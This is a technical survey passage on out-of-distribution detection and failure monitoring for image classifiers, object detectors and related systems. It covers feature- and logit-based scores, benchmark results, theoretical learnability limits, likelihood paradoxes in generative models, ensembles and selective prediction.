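Most detectors in this family read the features just before the final layer, here called **h**. The simplest idea is to measure how far **h** lies from the average features of the training images. Ordinary distance treats all directions alike, but features vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. With **μ** for the average features of a class and **Σ** for the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together, its square is

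*D*² = (**h** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**h** − **μ**)

If two uncorrelated features have means of zero and variances of 4 and 0.25, the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. Only (0, 2) is unusual, because a deviation of 2 is one standard deviation for the first feature but four for the second.

The detector computes *D*² for every class and uses the smallest value as its score. Relative Mahalanobis, a later refinement, subtracts from this score the squared distance to the average of all training images, so that features common to every class count for less. Mahalanobis++, another refinement, first scales every feature vector to length one, because the length can vary for reasons unrelated to how familiar the input is.

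Nearest-neighbour detectors work without the Mahalanobis distance's assumption that each class forms an ellipsoidal cloud. They scale each image's feature vector to length one, store the vectors of the training images, and use the distance from the new image's vector to its *k*-th closest stored vector as the score.

ReAct combines the features with the energy score. Unfamiliar images sometimes produce a few extremely high activations, which raise the logits and make the image look familiar. ReAct limits each activation to a value *c*, for example the 90th percentile on training data, and computes the logits and the energy from the result:

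*h*ᵢ → min(*h*ᵢ, *c*)

If a logit is the sum of the activations 0.5, 0.8 and 9, it equals 10.3. Capping each activation at *c* = 1 lowers the logit to 2.3. Logits for familiar images fall less because their activations rarely go so far above the limit.

Virtual-logit matching (ViM) also draws on both sources. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most and removes them from the new image's features. What remains, the residual **r**, is small for most training images. ViM multiplies its length by a constant *α* to make it comparable with a logit, treats it as the logit of an extra "unfamiliar" class, and computes the softmax share of that class:

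score = exp(*α*‖**r**‖) / (exp(*α*‖**r**‖) + Σ exp(*z*ᵢ))

With the logits (4, 1, 0), an extra logit of 1 gives a score of 0.04 and an extra logit of 5 gives 0.72.

Activation boxes, the method behind Outside-the-Box, need even less mathematics. For each class, the monitor stores the lowest and highest values that each neuron in a chosen layer reaches on the training images. These ranges form the class's box, and the monitor raises an alarm if any value falls outside its range. Designers can also cluster the training features and draw a box around each cluster, which leaves less empty space inside the boxes. Ferreira and colleagues note that some monitors save memory by recording only whether each neuron was active.

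Strict boxes raise many false alarms when a layer has many neurons. If a class has 1,000 training images, a new image from the same distribution has about a 2 in 1,001 chance of setting a new minimum or maximum on a given neuron. With 512 neurons, it will fall outside the range of about one neuron on average. Designers can widen the boxes, and *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a graded score.

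These methods differ widely in the computing resources they need. The table gives rough figures for ResNet-50, a common convolutional network with 2,048 final features, and ImageNet-1k, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images.

| Score | Data to store | Extra work per image |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, energy | a threshold | almost none |
| ODIN | a threshold and two settings | a gradient and a second run of the network |
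| ReAct | a threshold and *c* | recomputing the last layer |
| Boxes, one per class | 16 MB | two comparisons per feature |
| Virtual logit | up to 17 MB | one matrix multiplication |
| Mahalanobis | 25 MB | one matrix multiplication and 1,000 distances |
| Nearest neighbours | 10.5 GB | a search through the stored features |

### Near and far shifts

Detectors do much better on some unfamiliar images than on others, so benchmarks report results separately for two groups. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used collection of tests, calls a dataset "near" if only its content differs from the training data, and "far" if its style clearly differs as well. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) extended the comparison to nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1k. For ImageNet-1k, the near images come from SSB-hard and NINCO, whose classes resemble those of ImageNet. The far images include plants, close-ups of textures and a varied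 set of photographs.

Shin and Kim (2026) ran 18 detectors on this benchmark in *Don't Replace, Complement*. The table shows the AUROC for some of them on ResNet-50 and on ViT-B/16, a transformer.

| Detector | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.760 | 0.852 | 0.735 | 0.860 |
| Energy | 0.759 | 0.895 | 0.624 | 0.790 |
| ReAct | 0.774 | 0.937 | 0.693 | 0.857 |
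| Virtual logit | 0.720 | 0.926 | 0.770 | 0.929 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.686 | 0.903 | 0.739 | 0.907 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.554 | 0.741 | 0.790 | 0.927 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.747 | 0.951 | 0.799 | 0.933 |
| Mahalanobis++ with PLUS | 0.782 | 0.955 | 0.811 | 0.923 |

The best detectors correctly rank about 95 in 100 pairs of normal and shifted inputs when the shift is far, and about 80 when it is near. The order of the methods also depends on the network. On ResNet-50, energy detects far shifts better than softmax because it keeps information that softmax discards, but on ViT-B/16 it is worse than softmax on both kinds of shift. The plain Mahalanobis distance is one of the better detectors on ViT-B/16, but on ResNet-50 it is little better than chance for near shifts. Scaling the features to length one corrects most of this weakness.

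Shin and Kim propose PLUS, an addition to existing detectors that targets near shifts. An unfamiliar breed of dog activates most of the features that dogs usually activate, so general measures of familiarity change little. PLUS uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each feature vector by a few active directions out of 6,144. For each class, it selects the 16 most active directions and computes the squared Mahalanobis distance using only those. It then puts this distance and an existing detector's score on a common scale and adds half the distance to the score. This improved near detection for all 18 detectors on all seven networks they tested. The gain is modest for detectors that were already good, and far detection sometimes gets slightly worse. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, Mahalanobis++ with PLUS on ViT-B/16 still accepts 64% of the near images and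 27% of the far ones.

In the tests reported in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring*, activation boxes came second to relative Mahalanobis on near shifts from ImageNet-1k. On far shifts, the best general method was SCALE, which rescales activations instead of clipping them as ReAct does.

A network's training can also change how detectors rank. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed almost only in their training. ReAct and SCALE worked best with the original training recipe, which researchers had probably used to develop them. Newer recipes change the activation patterns that both methods rely on, and the two methods' results varied widely. SCALE still had the best average rank. GRAM, a 2020 method that compares statistics of activations across several layers, came second and was more consistent. Among models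 at least as accurate as the original network, detection got slightly worse as accuracy rose.

The same experiments support Guérin and colleagues' point that detecting unfamiliar images and catching errors are different tasks. On familiar images, the softmax score separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.85. Nearest neighbours reached 0.63, and GRAM reached 0.50, which is no better than chance. But GRAM was the best of the three at telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the network misclassified, with an AUROC of 0.90 against 0.68 for softmax.

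### Harder tests and flawed ones

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) found unfamiliar images very near the familiar ones inside ImageNet itself. Some of its validation images are mislabelled and show nothing from the 1,000 classes. One, labelled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish. Annotators checked 2,597 doubtful images and kept 655 for which they could name a class outside the list. The next table gives the share of unfamiliar images that a monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. EVA02-L is a more recent and more accurate network.

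| Test images | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|
| Plants (far) | 31% | 1% |
| OpenImage-O, varied photographs (far) | 45% | 6% |
| NINCO (near) | 59% | 17% |
| SSB-hard (near) | 73% | 33% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k (very near) | 80% | 65% |

Using a better network helps far more than using a better score, except on the hardest images. The figures for EVA02-L are probably too favorable, though. It was trained on the much larger ImageNet-21k before its final training on ImageNet-1k, so its training data included many classes that the tests count as unknown. All the figures also come from the best of 21 detectors for each network and dataset, picked after the test, whereas a developer has to choose a detector before putting it into operation. On the other hand, Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of images that had already misled human annotators, so its 65% is closer to a worst case than to a typical rate.

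Errors in the test data can make a detector's score too high or too low. Several older collections of "unfamiliar" images contain objects from ImageNet classes, so a detector loses points for rightly accepting those images. When Rozumnyi and colleagues used cleaned samples of eleven popular collections, the average share of images that EVA02-L wrongly accepted fell from 23% to 12%. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a different flaw, in which some researchers create a near test by labeling a class "unfamiliar" after the network has already trained on it. The detector's description of normal data then includes that class, so the resulting score is a poor measure of the detector.

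Standard tests also don't specify whether a detector should accept a familiar object in unfamiliar conditions. In "full-spectrum" tests, it should accept a known animal even in a drawing or in fog. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) found that every method it tested did much worse on these tests than on standard ones.

### Detectors built on vision-language models

A vision-language model has an image network and a text network, trained together to give a picture and a matching description similar lists of numbers. It can classify a picture by comparing it with class names, without training on labelled examples of those classes. The simplest detector for such a model, maximum concept matching, applies a softmax to the picture's similarities to the class names and uses the largest value as its score.

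NegLabel adds a list of names for things outside the known classes. If *s*(*t*) is the similarity between the picture and a name *t*, each name contributes *a*(*t*) = exp(*s*(*t*) / 0.01), and the score is the share that falls on the added names:

score = Σ *a*(added names) / (Σ *a*(known classes) + Σ *a*(added names))

Small differences in similarity have a large effect on the shares. If the only known class has a similarity of 0.28 and the only added name has 0.30, the added name receives a share of 0.88.

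The results depend on the list of words. The original version takes the words least similar to the known classes from WordNet, a dictionary database. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that, with this list, eight models let through an average of only 1% of the plant images, but 45% of NINCO and 75% of Fi-ImageNet-1k. They then asked a large language model for 20 close relatives of each known class, such as similar breeds or instruments. With these words, the average for Fi-ImageNet-1k fell to 59%, and the best model let through 51%, less than any conventional classifier they tested. But the average for the plants rose to 40%, because a list of close relatives has few words for things unlike the known classes. Combining the lists gave the lowest average over the other 13 collections, 47%.

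When the researchers gave the models the true names of the objects in Fi-ImageNet-1k, the average fell to 14%, and the best model's figure fell to 6%. The models can therefore tell most of these images apart when given the right names, but an operator can't supply names for objects that nobody expected.

### From classification to object detection

A classifier gives one answer for each image, while an object detector returns any number of boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence. Dario and colleagues point out that most detectors of unfamiliar inputs were made for classifiers and very few for object detectors. Their examples include VOS, which creates artificial outliers among the features while the network trains, and SAFE, which reads features from the object detector.

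Scores based on image statistics and autoencoders work unchanged for object detectors, since they don't use the detector itself. But they score the whole image, and a street scene nearly always contains something unfamiliar that doesn't affect pedestrian detection. Output scores carry over less well. A softmax over one class always equals 1, so it is useless for a network that detects only runways. Developers can instead set a threshold on the separate confidence value that such a network gives each box.

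Scores based on activations can use the features behind each predicted box, but if the network misses an object completely, there is no box to score. Classifiers don't have this gap. Dario and colleagues tested an activation-box monitor on their runway detector. On ordinary images, it caught about a fifth of the errors. The runway detector was wrong on 38% of the images that the monitor rejected, nearly twice the overall rate, so this monitor was far more selective than the one with image statistics. With the heaviest noise, the runway detector failed on 82% of the images, and the monitor caught only 6% of these failures, probably because the network often found no runway at all. *Don't Replace, Complement* still lists object detection as future work.

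For other tasks in a self-driving car, a monitor may not need access to the network's activations. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) trained monitors to predict the failures of two networks, one that draws a map of the lanes and one that plans the car's path. Training on labelled failures gave these monitors an advantage over scores that use only normal data. For the map network, a monitor that read the activations reached an AUROC of 0.780, and one that read only the finished map reached 0.825. For the planner, a monitor that read the activations reached 0.868, and one that read the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924.

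## Whether a classifier can recognise what it was never taught

Detectors that read a classifier's features or logits depend on a network that saw only familiar classes in training. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that no scoring formula can make such a detector reliable, because the scores measure the wrong thing. Their argument has four steps:

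1. Training rewards a classifier only for separating its own classes. If these are cats and trucks, features that distinguish cats from dogs don't reduce its errors, so the network may never learn them.
2. Scores based on features, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measure how unusual an image's features are. An unfamiliar object can have quite ordinary features.
3. Scores based on outputs, such as softmax confidence, measure how doubtful the label is. A network can assign a confident label to an object from none of its classes, and a doubtful one to a familiar image.
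4. A detector should estimate the probability that an image comes from a different distribution. Neither kind of score measures this, so the detector makes errors wherever the quantities differ.

The argument is strongest for networks with few classes. A network that separates 1,000 classes needs many features, and some of these will also distinguish objects outside those classes. Li and colleagues therefore ran experiments on both small and large networks.

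### Overlapping and irrelevant features

In a small experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) classified them with 95% accuracy. When the network was given pictures of dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from images of the three classes it was trained on with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

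For the large case, Li and colleagues used four networks trained on ImageNet-1k and three collections of unfamiliar images: close-ups of textures, the nature photographs of iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains other classes from the full ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", to separate the features of familiar images from those of unfamiliar ones. A real detector can't be trained this way, because its developers don't have the unfamiliar images in advance. Even so, the oracle could not fully separate the harder collections. Li and colleagues call its remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features, but the result applies only to linear rules. A method with a curved boundary, such as one based on the Mahalanobis distance, which is quadratic in the features, could in principle beat the oracle, so the oracle's error is an estimate of the minimum.

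Much of the detectors' error came from features irrelevant to the outliers. The researchers reduced the features to between 32 and 256 main directions of variation, computed from familiar and unfamiliar images together, and kept whichever number worked best. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average, and brought it nearly to the oracle's level for the two transformers.

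Extra directions make unfamiliar objects harder to detect because they add ordinary variation to the distance. If the features follow a bell curve in *d* directions, the squared Mahalanobis distance of familiar images averages *d*, with a standard deviation of √(2*d*). Suppose an unfamiliar object differs by five standard deviations in a single direction, which adds 25 to its squared distance. With 32 directions, the standard deviation of the squared distance is 8, so the object stands out by about three standard deviations. With 2,048 directions, it is 64, so the same increase is only about 0.4 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

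Developers can't simply keep the useful directions, because which directions are useful depends on the outliers. On one transformer, the 32 directions chosen using ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those images but worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist photographs. Refinements such as relative Mahalanobis and virtual-logit matching are designed to discount irrelevant directions using only familiar data, but they brought little or no improvement on the transformers.

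*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) concludes that, in object detectors, features should be read before the layers that serve only the known classes. In Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, those layers begin with the feature pyramid, which combines features at several scales. In Deformable DETR, they begin with the transformer.

### Doubt about the label

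Output scores depend on the features, so they also fail when the features overlap, but they can fail for other reasons too. Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small network, to distinguish cars from trucks. It labelled many dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k was similarly confident about pictures of stripes. Across 14 networks and the three outlier collections, a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones on average.

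The opposite error occurs with ambiguous images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of its classes, so more than one label is right and the network's confidence is low. Output scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. This is a weakness if the monitor is meant to detect unfamiliar images, but less of one if it is meant to catch errors, since the network may well get an ambiguous image wrong.

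The same caution applies to a language experiment by Li and colleagues. They tested a model trained on Multi-NLI, a collection of texts from many genres, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the 95% threshold, a monitor using the model's output scores accepted about 95% of the sentence pairs from SNLI, which come from image captions. But SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so the model can label these pairs correctly, and accepting them isn't necessarily a mistake.

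### Five attempted remedies

Combining feature scores and output scores would help if they failed on different images. Li and colleagues summed the normalised Mahalanobis and softmax scores. The sum worked better on textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Where the features of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap, neither score can distinguish the two.

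*Outlier exposure.* Here developers add unrelated images to the training data and train the network to be maximally unsure about them. With *K* classes, the target for these images is a probability of 1/*K* for each class:

loss = average of ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) over training images + *α* · average of ℓ(*f*(*x*′), *u*) over outliers

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in classification, *u* is the uniform target and *α* sets the weight of the outliers. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with *α* = 0.5. Detection improved for most collections of new classes, but not for the handwritten digits of MNIST, which look least like the outliers used in training. The network also became less accurate, and its accuracy on altered images of familiar classes, such as noisy or blurred ones, fell by more than 10%. This is a serious drawback for a system that has to keep working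 in haze or with a slightly dirty lens.

*An extra class.* Developers can also train the network to put outliers in an extra class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of outliers, and tested it on the other classes of CIFAR-100. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, because they resemble cups, but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

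*Ensembles and Bayesian networks.* These methods consider many plausible networks instead of one. They split the uncertainty of the averaged prediction into two parts:

H(average prediction) = average H(prediction) + disagreement

H is the entropy. If one network is certain of "cat" and another of "dog", their average prediction is fifty-fifty, which has one bit of entropy, all of it from disagreement. If both networks predict fifty-fifty, the entropy is again one bit, but none of it comes from disagreement. High disagreement should reveal images far from the training data, but disagreement shrinks as the training set grows, because fewer networks remain plausible, even though unfamiliar objects still exist. In a test with a Bayesian final layer on top of fixed features, detection got worse with more training data and approached the result for a single network. The test is weaker evidence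 about ensembles of separately trained networks, which can agree on all familiar images and still disagree on others.

Larger models and broader training data help. At the 95% threshold, softmax accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD with a ResNet-50 and 56% with DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network pretrained on images from the internet. But even with the larger network, the oracle's error was above 5%, and the best of six scores performed worse than the oracle. The gain is smaller still when the classes are very similar. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the collection of mislabelled ImageNet pictures, Rozumnyi and colleagues found that a detector built on DINOv3, with 6.7 billion parameters, accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar images. The figure for EVA02-L, which has about a twentieth as many parameters, was 65%.

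### Why likelihood misleads

Another approach uses a generative model instead of the classifier. The model learns the distribution of the training images, and some types can compute a likelihood *p*(*x*) for any image, so a monitor can reject images with a low likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail badly. They studied normalising flows, which turn images into simple noise by reversible steps and can therefore compute the likelihood exactly. A flow trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers of SVHN than to its own training images. The same reversal occurred between clothing and handwritten digits, and between faces and house numbers. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, found it independently.

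Part of the explanation that Nalisnick and colleagues give is that the foreign images vary less. Suppose that a small colour picture consists of 3,072 values, each varying independently around zero with a variance of 1. Then

log *p*(*x*) = constant − ‖*x*‖² / 2

The squared length ‖*x*‖² is about 3,072 for a training image. A foreign image whose values have half the variance has a squared length of about 1,536, so its log-likelihood is 768 higher. The most likely image of all is a uniform grey square, which looks like none of the training images.

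Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, offer the related explanation that the images a model typically produces need not lie where its density is highest, just as the grey square is likely but not typical. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) turns this idea into a test that worked in many of the difficult cases, but its results varied widely between generative models. Li and colleagues object that "typical" depends on what is measured. In the example above, the grey square is highly atypical in length, which is zero for the square and about 55 for training images, but typical in average pixel value, which is zero for both.

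Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame the models instead, arguing that they estimate the true distribution wrongly. Better estimates might then solve the problem. Li and colleagues disagree, because *p*(*x*) describes only the familiar data, whereas a detector needs to know how much more likely *x* is under some other distribution:

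*p*(*x* | foreign) / *p*(*x*)

In their example, familiar data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and foreign data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A model with the correct mean of 0 detects the foreign data with an AUROC of 0.86. As the model's mean moves left, the AUROC rises towards 0.92, even though the model fits the familiar data increasingly poorly.

The same conflict appears with real images. Among flows trained on faces, those with better likelihoods were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained flows match and often beat fully trained ones. Newer types of model have trouble too. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. It was trained on ImageNet-1k but often restored noisy pictures of textures accurately, and in those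 cases its error could not be used to tell that the pictures were unlike its training data.

Researchers have tried many corrections, such as comparing two models' likelihoods or adjusting for image complexity. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, compares each image with stored training images and disturbs it more strongly the less it resembles them. This restored the expected order of likelihoods even when the flow received only meaningless noise in place of the image, which suggests that the improvement comes mostly from the comparison with stored images. The problem may also matter less outside image data, since *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the observation that the reversal is rare in tables.

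### What theory permits

Zhang and colleagues proved that no detector can guarantee better-than-chance performance without assumptions about which outliers matter. If a detector accepts any images, the outliers could consist entirely of those images.

In learning theory, detection is learnable for a collection of possible situations if some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, comes as close as desired to the lowest possible error in every one of them. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that this is impossible if familiar and foreign data may overlap in any way. Even without overlap, detection by fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee has little practical value.

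In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) examined which further assumptions help, and whether one sample size is enough for every situation in the collection or the required size depends on the situation.

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable? | One sample size for all situations? |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| A gap wider than a known distance *τ* | yes | yes, if the familiar data fill a region of limited size |
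| A smooth density for the familiar or the foreign data | yes | yes, under the same condition |
| Familiar data fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | not in two or more dimensions | no |
| Convex region, and the familiar data have a density | yes | no |

When a gap separates familiar inputs from foreign ones, a detector can simply accept any input within *τ* of a training example. Foreign inputs are always further away, so it never accepts one. It does reject familiar inputs in areas the training data don't yet cover, but these areas shrink as the data grow. The amount of data needed rises quickly with the number of dimensions. If covering the region takes ten intervals per dimension, three dimensions need 1,000 cells and ten dimensions need ten billion.

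The theory is therefore consistent with the good benchmark results on far shifts. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable when foreign images differ clearly in both content and style, but that developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have such favourable properties.

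### When detection does work

A network with narrow training can still fail to recognise a far shift. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose training images all came from one domain, such as tissue slides or satellite pictures. If every training image is a tissue slide, the features that mark it as one don't help the network choose between classes. The paper proves that a network which keeps only the information it needs for its labels loses these features completely. Real networks discard less information, and the experiments did not measure the loss directly, but the detectors behaved much as the theorem would suggest. The table gives averages over ten such domains, for a ResNet-50 at the 95% threshold.

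| Detector | New classes accepted, same domain | Images accepted, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Nearest neighbours on DINOv2 features | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 filter, then nearest neighbours | 64.3% | 2.5% |

The filter uses DINOv2 without further training on the narrow domain. It rejects an image if the distance to its neighbours exceeds a limit that 99% of the training images meet. The remaining images go to a detector that reads the task network. This nearly solves the problem of foreign domains, and it doesn't seem to depend on DINOv2 having been trained on similar images. With colon tissue as the familiar domain, only 0.1% of chest X-rays were accepted using DINOv2 features, although DINOv2 had probably been trained on neither domain. But the filter doesn't help with new classes within the domain, and nearly two-thirds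 of these still get through. It also needs clean training data. In a collection of rock photographs, outliers such as a marble countertop pushed the limit so high that the filter let through about half of the foreign images.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* responds to Li and colleagues and supports their distinction between information that a network holds and information that a detector can use. In 19 tests on documents, text and images, a linear classifier with access to outliers reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00 using the network's responses to small internal disturbances. No detector without that access matched it. For one newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, the linear classifier reached 0.88, while the other detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60. So the features often contain the difference between outliers and familiar inputs, but detectors without access to outliers lack the information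 needed to locate it.

Some severe failures occur only because the network was trained on the class used to test the detector. In the same paper, one detector scored 0.326 on office memos, far below chance, but 0.911 after the researcher removed memos from the training data and retrained the network.

Engineers often know more about future outliers than these experiments assume. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists foreseeable causes of shifts, including blurred cameras, worn sensor mountings that vibrate, software that confuses Celsius with Fahrenheit, and heavier rain than the designers expected. A team can record or simulate such faults, choose the features that reveal them, and measure how many the monitor catches. Knowing the likely faults lets the team make the kind of assumption about outliers that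 the impossibility theorems leave out. But the examples have to cover each type of fault. Examples of cups and skyscrapers prepared the network for bottles but not for hamsters in the experiment with keyboards and porcupines.

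## Predicting the model's own errors and setting the threshold

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would still miss errors on familiar ones. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), for example, a network failed on ordinary medical scans. Error predictors instead estimate how likely the current prediction is to be wrong, so they target the model scope directly. Like other monitors, they produce only a score, so engineers need a way to choose the threshold.

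### Uncertainty from noise and from missing data

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the input. If haze hides the far end of a runway, the far corners could lie in several places, and training on more hazy images would not reveal which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data. A network that has seen only fresh runway markings may misplace the corners of a runway with faded ones, and training on pictures of faded markings would help. After an alarm, flying closer may resolve aleatoric uncertainty, but epistemic uncertainty usually remains until the developers retrain the network.

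The entropy formula for ensembles separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual predictions counts as aleatoric, and the disagreement between the networks counts as epistemic. Suppose four of five networks give a runway a probability of 0.9 and one gives it 0.1. Their average prediction has an entropy of 0.83 bits, of which 0.47 are aleatoric and 0.36 epistemic. Rahman and colleagues describe a driving-simulator experiment in which this disagreement showed promise for predicting imminent crashes.

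### Ensembles and dropout

A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several copies of the same network, each trained from different random starting weights. An ensemble of five takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. During training, dropout switches off a random share of the neurons at each step so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the network repeatedly on the same image, and use the spread of the answers to measure uncertainty. This saves training time and memory, but not running time. A computer that can process 30 images a second with one run per image can process only 1.5 a second with 20 runs per image.

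Both methods approximate a Bayesian network, which would weight every possible setting of its parameters by how well it explains the training data. Ferreira and colleagues consider exact methods far too slow for real-time use, and the approximations either still too slow or not reliable enough for safety-critical systems.

An ensemble also needs members that differ. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested a version that needs less compute, in which five final layers share all the earlier ones. Its softmax confidence separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.851 for a single final layer. All five layers use the same features, so their predictions differ little.

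Separately trained networks did much better in a hospital. Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, studied a system that a cancer centre in Texas already uses to outline the liver on CT scans. The system runs five networks that its developers trained on different parts of the data, so comparing their outlines takes little extra computation. For each pair of networks, the monitor computes the share of points on the two liver surfaces that lie within 2 millimetres of the other surface. The alarm score rises as the average agreement between the outlines falls.

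Three readers judged which outlines would need major editing and found 13 such failures among 400 scans from the hospital and 5 among 100 from elsewhere. The comparison of surfaces detected them with AUROCs of 0.97 and 1.00, while softmax confidence reached only 0.64 and 0.60. The most common failure was leaving out part of an enlarged left lobe. Softmax may do badly because confidence over the rest of the scan hides such a local fault. The monitor caught all 18 failures, but 18 is a small sample. A monitor that misses 15% of failures would still catch all 18 about one time in 20.

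### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a classifier answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold, and passes the remaining cases to a person or another system. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually risk. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Researchers draw it for systems as different as a cell-image classifier, in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), and language models, in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026).

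The next table gives the curve for five predictions, from the most to the least confident.

| Prediction added | Coverage | Errors among accepted predictions | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 20% | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| correct | 40% | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| wrong | 60% | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| correct | 80% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| wrong | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

The area under the curve, or AURC, is the average of the five risks, 0.197. Lower is better. A perfect ranking would put both errors last and give 0.130, the lowest possible AURC for a model with two errors in five predictions. Researchers often subtract this minimum to get the excess AURC, here 0.067, which measures only how badly the score ranks the errors. A random ranking would have an expected risk of 40% at every coverage.

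The curve depends only on the order of the scores. As *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) points out, any strictly increasing change to the confidence leaves the curve unchanged. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), for example, an image classifier had an average confidence of 0.981 but was right 92.4% of the time. Its developers could rescale the confidence values to match its accuracy without improving the ranking of its errors. For a monitor that only accepts or rejects, the ranking matters more than this match, because the engineers can put the threshold anywhere on the scale.

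### Learning from past failures

Developers can also train a second network to predict when the monitored model will fail, which robotics researchers call introspection. They run the model on labelled data, mark each result as a success or a failure, and train the second network on these marks.

The second network can predict more than a yes or no. Rahman and colleagues describe several versions:

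- For a small drone, a monitor used the camera image and the apparent motion between frames to predict whether the drone would fail to navigate safely.
- For a robot that avoids obstacles, a monitor marked the patches of the image where the vision system was likely to miss an obstacle or report one that wasn't there.
- For a pedestrian detector, a monitor used the results of earlier visits to the same place to decide whether the robot could drive itself there.

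ConfidNet, a related method, produces a graded measure of trust by estimating the probability that a classifier gives to the true class. It has to learn this estimate because the system doesn't know the true class in operation. If a classifier gives "dog" 0.6 and "cat" 0.4 for a picture of a cat, its softmax confidence is 0.6, but its true-class probability is 0.4. Across many images, the true-class probability separates correct from wrong predictions better than softmax confidence does, because it is low whenever the model strongly favours a wrong class.

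All these methods need failures to learn from, and good models produce few of them. The ResNet of Guérin and colleagues made 127 errors on 50,000 training images, or about one in 394. Errors on training images may also differ from those the model makes later on new data. Developers can set aside labelled data to collect more realistic failures, but this leaves less data for training the main model. Like the main model, a second network trained to predict failures may be unreliable in conditions missing from its training data, such as snow if it has only seen failures in rain.

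### Checking predictions against each other

A consistency check looks for predictions that can't all be right. A pedestrian who appears in frames 1, 2, 4 and 5 of a video was almost certainly there in frame 3 too. Rahman and colleagues describe a method that links detections across frames into tracks and treats a gap in a track as a possible missed object. The method also uses a pair of cameras. It calculates where an object in the left image should appear in the right one, based on the object's distance, and treats a missing detection there as another warning.

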